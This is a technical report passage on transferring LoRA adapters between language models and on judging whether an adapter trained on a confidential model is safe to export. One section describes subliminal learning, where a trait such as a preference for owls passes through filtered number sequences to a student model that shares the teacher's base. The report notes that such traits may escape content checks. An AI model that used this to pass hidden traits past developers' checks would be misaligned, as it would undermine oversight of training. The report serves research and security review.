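The adapted model was also confident on prompts where the adapter changed little, but training on them added at most 1.7 points, so confidence alone wasn't enough to produce the larger gains. This is some evidence that those gains came from the adapter and not from distillation in general. It doesn't rule out the answer format as the cause, since an unadapted answer in a different format would also have a high perplexity.

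Another model can replace the unadapted source model. When a different model supplied the comparison answers on MBPP, Gemma 7B gained 13.4 points, almost the same as before. The adapted source model is still needed because it supplies both the training answers and the perplexities.

Jung and Kim (2026) apply a similar idea to single tokens in *TiTok*. For each token of a synthetic answer, they compare the probability that the source model gives it with and without the adapter:

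$$\text{excess}(y_i) = \log p_{\text{with}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{without}}(y_i)$$

A token has a high excess if the original adapter made it much more likely, and the new adapter trains on the tokens with the highest excess. If the original adapter raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the excess is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability is 0.9 with and without the adapter, the excess is zero and the token contains nothing specific to the adapter. The method therefore also needs the source model, both with and without the original adapter.

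### Comparing answers across vocabularies

A text answer contains only the teacher's final choice. The probabilities behind that choice contain more information, but they are hard to compare between models that number their vocabulary entries differently, as Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 do.

In Heirloom, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only the permitted answers, such as the 15 film tags. Each model looks up the first token of every tag in its own vocabulary and reads off its score z for that token. It then turns the 15 scores into probabilities:

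$$p(\ell \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_\ell}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

Both models now have 15 numbers in the same order. If two tags began with the same token, the system would use the first position where they differ.

Training makes the student's probabilities, p_S, match the teacher's, p_T, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p_T \parallel p_S) = \sum_{\ell} p_T(\ell)\,\log\frac{p_T(\ell)}{p_S(\ell)}$$

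Suppose the teacher gives a film a probability of 0.6 for "dark comedy" and 0.4 for "violence", while the student gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both models rank the same tag first, but the divergence is 0.31, and it falls to zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training on the top tag alone would instead push the student's probability for "dark comedy" towards 1. Matching all 15 probabilities gave accuracies 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than using the top tag on the three upgrades that Chen and colleagues tested.

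The teacher's probabilities for 128 films take up only about 3.8 KB, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of the Qwen3-1.7B adapter. The phone can store them, unload the old model, and then train the new adapter, so it never has to hold both models in memory at once.

Headline generation has no fixed list of answers, so the teacher generates a headline for each article, and the student trains on that text, tokenized with its own vocabulary. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the teacher's next-token probabilities, sorted by size so that the two vocabularies didn't have to match. The score changed by +0.25 points on one upgrade and −0.05 on the other, both well within the uncertainty. Sorting discards which token each probability belongs to, which may be why adding the probabilities made so little difference.

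### Heirloom's results beside retraining on real labels

Chen and colleagues include an adapter trained on the new model with the user's real tags, a comparison missing from the Trans-LoRA tables. They also test three sources of prompts: up to 128 of the user's own films without their tags, 512 films from public data, and 512 film descriptions generated by the new model. The figures are changes in tagging accuracy, in points, relative to the old model with the user's adapter.

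| Adapter on the new model | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tagging adapter | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| Distilled on the user's stored films | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Distilled on public films | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Distilled on self-generated films | −1.3 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Stored films, teacher without the user's adapter | −10.6 | −15.0 | −14.1 |
| Retrained on the user's tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

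Distillation on stored films recovered 88% to 97% of the benefit of personalisation, on a scale where the general adapter scores 0% and retraining scores 100%. This is the best result for any method that moves an adapter to a model with different layers and a different vocabulary. But the old adapter had trained on those same films, and the teacher's answers largely reproduce the user's tags for them, even though the phone no longer stores those tags.

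Distillation on self-generated films is a stricter test of transfer, because neither the prompts nor the student contains anything about the user. It still recovered 69% to 84% of the benefit. On the Qwen3-4B refresh, it recovered 81%, compared with about half for direct copying.

The control, which Trans-LoRA lacked, used the teacher without the user's adapter. This teacher answered for the same stored films, and the student trained in the same way, so any benefit from the prompts or from distillation itself should also appear in the control. The control student scored 4.8 points above the general adapter on Qwen3.5-2B and slightly below it on the other two models. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the user's adapter, so it is much better evidence of transfer than the gains in Trans-LoRA.

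The method works less well when a model can't easily imitate the prompts. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on product reviews, where the model predicts the user's rating from one to five. For the first 20 users, self-generated reviews recovered 49% of the benefit on Qwen3.5-4B and 64% on Phi-4-mini, while public reviews recovered 79% and 84%. Self-generated reviews may be too uniform, or express their rating too plainly, to reveal how a particular user grades a mixed review.

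A small sample can also leave out too much of a long user history. For all 100 users on Qwen3.5-4B, distillation on 128 stored reviews scored 0.9 points below the old model, while distillation on all 450 scored 0.7 points above it. Retraining on all 450 with the real ratings scored 1.3 points above the old model. Losing the real ratings therefore lowered the score less (0.6 points) than cutting the reviews to 128 did (1.6 points).

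### Why filters helped in some tests and not in others

Chen and colleagues also adapted both published filters to film tagging. The new model generated 2,048 film descriptions, and each filter kept 512 of them. Changes are given in points relative to 512 unfiltered descriptions.

| Filter | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-LoRA's discriminator | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
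| TuneShift-KD's comparison | −3.1 | −2.8 | −1.2 |

All three results for the discriminator are compatible with no effect, although it was good at telling real data from synthetic. Given one real film and one synthetic film, it rated the real one as more likely to be real 91% to nearly 100% of the time. This accuracy may explain the lack of a clear effect. If a discriminator can recognise almost every synthetic prompt, hardly any of those prompts resemble the real data, and choosing the best 512 doesn't change that. Guan and colleagues raise a related objection to Trans-LoRA, that it trains a discriminator to reject synthetic prompts and then relies on it to find good ones.

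The TuneShift-KD filter probably did harm because it addresses a problem that film tagging doesn't have. In maths, a weak teacher gives many wrong answers, and the filter removes some of them. When the task is to predict a user's taste, the student is supposed to learn the teacher's prediction, even if that prediction is uncertain. Choosing the films on which the personal adapter made the most difference also leaves out most ordinary films, so the student trains on an unusual sample.

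Neither result is a fair test of the original methods. Chen and colleagues replaced TuneShift-KD's two thresholds with a ranking, and only 51% to 70% of the chosen films would have passed the thresholds. The unfiltered films also came from a separate batch. A better baseline would have been 512 films picked at random from the same 2,048.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on Wikipedia text transferred nothing in the Trans-LoRA experiment, but data unrelated to a trait can transfer it between two copies of the same model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed outputs containing anything other than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60%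 of the time, compared with 12% before training.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the base by a small weight change δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how the base's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by about Jδ. If the student starts as the same base and trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

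$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\, \delta$$

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the prompts, including requests for numbers, the student moves towards the teacher's weights or at worst sideways, never away from them. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a single small step.

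The argument fails for a student with a different base. A different matrix relates changes in the student's weights to changes in its outputs, so the two copies of J no longer combine into a square. The first step also has to correct the ordinary differences between the two base models, which may be much larger than the adapter's effect. The Wikipedia result fits this, since Llama 2 7B and 13B have different widths and can't share starting weights. But it is only one experiment, and it measured reasoning skill rather than a preference.

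A skill transfers to another model family only if the prompts require it and the teacher's answers show it. A user's taste in films meets both conditions, because 15 probabilities for a film express it directly. A method for solving maths problems shows in a worked solution but not in a final number. A habit that appears only after one phrase will be missing from the synthetic data unless a prompt contains that phrase.

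A model and its refreshed version share much of their training, so a new adapter might pick up traits from the teacher's answers that checking those answers for unwanted content wouldn't reveal. The experiments on distilling adapters measured only the intended task. Repeating the owl experiment with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and its refreshed version as the student would show how much further training it takes to stop such traits from transferring.

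## Judging an adapter trained on a confidential model

Suppose an outside researcher has trained an adapter on a company's confidential model, through a service like Tinker that keeps the base weights on the company's servers. When the project ends, the researcher asks to take the adapter file away. A reviewer at the company has to work out what anyone could do with the file without the confidential model, and how much of that they could do anyway by training an open model.

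### What each kind of access permits

How the holder of an adapter can judge it depends on what else they have. With text access, they can send prompts to the confidential model with the adapter attached and read its answers.

| Method | File only | File and a related public model | File and text access | File and the source's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Only if an open model has the right shapes | Yes | As with the file only | Yes |
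| Weight mapping | No | Roughly, with the public model in the source's place | No | Yes |
| Converter fitted to activations | No | Roughly, with the public model in the source's place | No | Yes |
| Further training from the copied adapter | If the file loads and the holder has data | Yes, with data | As with the file only | Yes, with data |
| Distillation | No | Only from the public model with the copied adapter | Yes | Yes |

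Someone who has only the adapter file cannot use most transfer methods. Weight mapping requires the source model's matrices, a converter requires its activations, and distillation requires its responses to prompts. The remaining option is to copy the adapter onto an open model whose layers have the right widths and whose weights descend from the same starting point as the source model's, since copying is of little use when only the widths match.

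A holder with labelled data could also put trainable matrices on each side of the adapter, as CAST does, and fit them to the labels instead of the source model's outputs. But the matrices would then learn the task from the labels, and a random adapter between them might work just as well.

Having a public model related to the confidential one matters most. Copied adapters kept about half the benefit of personalisation after the Qwen refresh, and at least 87% of the gain from direct training after the lighter Mistral update.

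A researcher who can query the adapted model can distill it without the adapter file, by collecting its answers and training an open model on them. Refusing to export the adapter while continuing to serve it therefore protects less than it seems to. Returning only text rules out the filters that Guan and colleagues and Jung and Kim use, which need the source's token probabilities, but it doesn't prevent plain distillation.

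Someone with the source model's weights can use every method but hardly needs to, since they can run the adapter on the model it was trained on. Only the company, or someone who has stolen the weights, is in this position. The company's access is useful for testing, because it can try conversions that the researcher couldn't.

A search found no published test that tried to move an ordinary adapter to an unrelated model without access to the source model. Guan and colleagues' work comes closest, but their method still needs the adapted source model. The "No" entries under "File only" are therefore based on what the methods require, not on observed failures.

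### Skill from the data and skill from the model

A transferred adapter can improve an open model for two reasons. It may contain what the researcher's data taught, which the researcher could also teach an open model directly. Or it may contain something that only the confidential model could supply. The surplus helps to separate them:

$$\text{surplus} = \text{score with transferred adapter} - \text{score with directly trained adapter}$$

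Both adapters must be trained on the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model scores 50 alone, 58 after direct training on the researcher's data, and 57 with the transferred adapter. The transferred adapter adds 7 points, so it is clearly of some use without its original base model. But its surplus over direct training is −1, so there is no sign that it transferred anything confidential. If the model scored 66 with the transferred adapter instead, the surplus would be 8, which the researcher's data alone would not explain.

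The surplus is a net figure. An adapter could lose 5 points because it fits the open model badly, gain 4 from the confidential model's skill, and also end at 57. The holder would be no better off than with direct training, which is what matters to the reviewer today. But a better transfer method might recover the lost 5 points, which would make the surplus 4.

In reinforcement learning, "the same data" can mean either the same tasks or the same recorded attempts. Suppose the open model scores 58 after learning from its own attempts at the researcher's tasks, 66 after training on the confidential model's successful attempts, and 64 with the transferred adapter. The surplus is 6 against the first baseline and −2 against the second. The adapter has probably transferred some of the confidential model's skill, but the recorded attempts are an even better source of it, so a company that lets the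 researcher keep them gains little by withholding the adapter.

A low surplus doesn't make an adapter safe to publish, either. If the researcher's data taught a dangerous skill, a copied adapter could pass that skill to people who never had the data. In that case, the relevant number is the gain over the open model alone, which was 7 points in the first example.

### Transfers from a stronger model to a weaker one

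A confidential model is likely to be stronger than the open models an outsider could load the adapter on. The main successes in moving adapters have been from weaker models to stronger ones. Wang and colleagues moved theirs to larger or newer models, and Chen and colleagues to newer ones. Three of Jung and Kim's four transfers went from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, partly to test whether a weaker model could help a newer, stronger one. The fourth was from Mistral 7B to itself. Jung and Kim report an average gain of 9.94% over the target model alone.

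We can't calculate a surplus from that gain because Jung and Kim's three baselines are the target alone and two forms of distillation, with no directly trained baseline. Trans-LoRA also lacks one. Heirloom includes one, and distillation on stored films had a slightly negative surplus on all three upgrades, though each 95% interval includes zero.

Xia and colleagues ran the closest thing to a strong-to-weak test of ordinary language-model adapters. They moved adapters from three models to Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 74.5% on three of their benchmarks without an adapter. All three source models scored higher.

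| Source of the adapter | Source's average without an adapter | Relative change in Llama's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.0% | −0.20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.5% | +1.66% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.1% | +2.63% |

The adapter from the strongest source model helped least. Three sources are too few to establish a trend, and Cross-LoRA may have removed much of each adapter during transfer, but these results give no reason to expect more benefit from a stronger source.

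Xia and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest training adapters on a "learner" model that suits the task and moving them to a weaker "receiver", because some transferred adapters beat directly trained ones. In their table, this happens in five of 16 cases. In three of the five, direct training had lowered the score, and in a fourth the margin is 0.02 points. In the fifth, Gemma on ARC-Challenge, the margin is 1.65 points, which is less than one standard error. Across all 16 cases, transferred adapters score about 0.4 points lower on average than directly trained ones.

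The OLMo experiments by Lin and colleagues are a cleaner test of transfer direction, because every checkpoint was fine-tuned on the same maths examples. However, they transferred full diff vectors rather than adapters. All ten transfers from a later checkpoint to an earlier, weaker one had a negative surplus on GSM8K, from −2.8 to −37.8 points, and six left the target worse than it was without the transfer.

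The picture changes if the holder has the training data too. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the checkpoints after adding the diff vectors, and this usually beat ordinary fine-tuning. The GSM8K scores were:

| Target | Fine-tuned directly | Starting with a diff vector from the weakest other checkpoint | Starting with a diff vector from checkpoint 5, the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 48.1 |
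| Checkpoint 2 | 50.7 | 56.9 | 55.6 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 76.2 |

Starting from the strongest checkpoint's diff vector added 0.5 to 4.9 points, but starting from the weakest checkpoint's did better in three of the four cases. The gain is more likely to come from extra training than from transfer of the stronger model's skill, since the diff vector already reflected one round of training on the same maths examples. Any test that allows retraining therefore needs a control that starts from an adapter trained on a weak open model with the same data.

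*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* moved object adapters from SDXL to its compressed version, SSD-1B. These adapters also had a negative surplus, whether they were copied or converted.

These results suggest that moving an adapter from a strong model to a weak one is more likely to lose skill than to carry extra skill over. But the evidence comes from small models, and none of the experiments moved an adapter trained by reinforcement learning on a much stronger source, which is the case where extra skill seems most likely to carry over.

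### Cases that need a separate check

The most important exception is a confidential model that the company built from a public one. The company knows the model's origin even if the researcher doesn't, and it should assume that the adapter will work to some extent on the public original.

The company should also check where training started. If it keeps its own tuning as an adapter and the researcher's training continued from that adapter, the exported file contains both. In Heirloom, for example, each personal adapter began as the phone maker's general tagging adapter. Someone who applied such a file to a public base could get the company's own tuning. This could improve the public model a lot, as when the Llama 3.1 diff vector made Llama 3.0 much better at maths than Meta's own tuned version. Starting the researcher's adapter from scratch avoids the problem.

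A company might also later release an open, cut-down version of its confidential model, much as SSD-1B is a cut-down version of SDXL. Adapters trained on the confidential model could then be copied to the open one. A small model trained only on the larger one's outputs is less of a concern because it would have its own internal coordinates.

If the company releases the confidential model, or someone steals it, the adapter works at full strength because it doesn't have to transfer to another model. Most adapters would add little to the harm, since anyone with the weights could train their own. An adapter matters more if it removes safeguards or was trained on scarce data.

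Some types of adapter contain part of the base model even before training. PiSSA, which Farhadzadeh and colleagues list among methods that tune a base model's singular values, initializes A and B from the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix. For a weight matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), an ordinary adapter's product BA starts at zero, while a rank-1 PiSSA adapter's product starts with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0). The untrained PiSSA file therefore contains the matrix's strongest direction and how much the matrix stretches vectors along it.

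At rank 16, in a matrix 4,096 wide, this exposes 16 of 4,096 directions. That is far too little to rebuild the model, but weight mapping needs this kind of information. Subtracting the starting values before release isn't a complete fix, because the result can still contain the base's directions. Allowing only ordinary adapters is simpler.

Even an ordinary adapter reveals some of the architecture. Suppose the file shows 36 layers of width 4,096, with query and output matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, key and value matrices of 4,096 by 1,024, and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 12,288. Each layer then has about 193 million weights, and the model has about 6.9 billion, not counting its vocabulary weights. Layer names can reveal more. Chen and colleagues' adapters for Qwen3.5 modify special matrices in the linear-attention layers, so the names would show which layers use that mechanism. The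 company can rename layers before export, but it has to keep the widths for the adapter to fit.

The researcher's data may also be private, or may belong to someone else. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers can use membership inference on a model with a low-rank adapter to try to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. The old personal model in Heirloom could also largely reproduce its user's tags. Inferring membership and reproducing tags both involve running the adapted model, so the risk is greatest when the adapter's holder has the source model or a closely related one. The adapter file alone may still reveal something about the data.

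Finally, an exported adapter might fit an open model but have been trained on the confidential model's outputs. It needs no transfer, because it was trained on the open model it will be used with. Its use of those outputs matters if the company prohibits training on them. Checking whether the adapter is compatible with the confidential model would not reveal this problem, so the reviewer should ask both which base the adapter fits and where its training data came from.

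### The arguments over export

The main argument for permitting export is that refusal would protect very little. A researcher who brought their own labelled data can train an open model on it the same afternoon, and the available evidence suggests that this usually works better than transferring an adapter. This argument doesn't apply when the confidential model generated the training data, as in reinforcement learning, or when the adapter will go to people who don't have the data.

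Researchers also have good reasons to want the adapter file. With it, they can examine the weights, let others check their results, and keep their work if the company retires the model or ends the arrangement. This matters most when the research is critical of the company. The company could offer to store the adapter and run it on request. That would preserve some of the value, but researchers would depend on the company they are studying, and others could not examine the weights independently.

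However, exporting an adapter can't be undone. The reviewer has to consider every open model that might appear while copies of the file exist, and the company can't test those now. This is a serious objection to export if the company expects to release a related model. It is weaker otherwise, because a new open model from another developer would have its own internal coordinates, and being more capable wouldn't make the adapter work on it.

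Better transfer methods might change that. Some relationships within an adapter don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as how strongly one layer's adapter responds to the output of an earlier layer's adapter, and none of the methods described earlier uses them. A cautious reviewer could reasonably refuse release on these grounds when the stakes are very high, but the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any research output from a confidential model, including text.

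The case for refusing export is strongest for adapters trained by reinforcement learning on skills that open models lack. Export seems easier to justify for an ordinary adapter trained on the researcher's own labelled data, if the confidential model has no public relative and a test supports export.

### A test the company could run before release

The company has the source model, so it can test more than an outsider could. The test could run as follows:

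1. Inspect the file. Confirm that it contains only ordinary A and B matrices, that training started from scratch, and that the configuration and layer names don't reveal more than intended.
2. Choose the open targets. They should include any relative of the confidential model, any model whose shapes match, and at least one strong model that an outsider would realistically use.
3. Copy the adapter wherever it loads, at several strengths up to about three times normal. The medical adapter that Nutter and colleagues copied appeared harmless until they raised its strength.
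4. Convert or distil the adapter to the strongest open target, using the source model.
5. Train adapters directly on each target with the same data and well-chosen settings. For reinforcement learning, train one set on the tasks and another on the recorded attempts.
6. Compare the scores with the usual controls, and have each model write some free text.

In step 4, the holder gets more help than they would really have. A low surplus there is reassuring, but it isn't a strict upper limit, because distillation passes on only what the prompts bring out. A high surplus means the confidential skill can move to an open model, but the reviewer still has to ask whether anyone could move it without the source.

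The test also needs a positive control. The company could load the adapter on an earlier checkpoint of the confidential model, where at least some of the adapter's effect should survive. If the test detects no effect there, it probably isn't sensitive enough to rule one out on other models.

The company should set the largest acceptable surplus before it sees any results. Chen and colleagues similarly fixed in advance how much accuracy an upgrade could lose and still count as maintaining it. They required an average change of no worse than −2 points and an interval that stayed above −4, and they note that this is a practical rule, not a formal test of equivalence. For export, the rule should apply to the top of the interval, because a result that is "not significantly above zero" could come from a test that was too small.

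Take the earlier example, with a surplus of −1, and suppose the limit is 2 points. If exactly one of the two adapters is right on a share d of the n questions, the standard error of the surplus is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With d = 0.2 and 500 questions, the standard error is 2 points, so the 95% interval reaches up to about +2.9 and the adapter fails. With 2,000 questions, it falls to 1 point and the interval reaches only about +1.0.

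That still leaves out the noise from training the comparison adapter. If its score varies by 2 points from run to run, averaging four runs reduces the standard error from this source to 1 point. The combined standard error is then about 1.4 points, the interval reaches +1.8, and the adapter narrowly passes. With only one training run, the interval would reach about +3.4 and the adapter would fail, leaving the researcher without the file.
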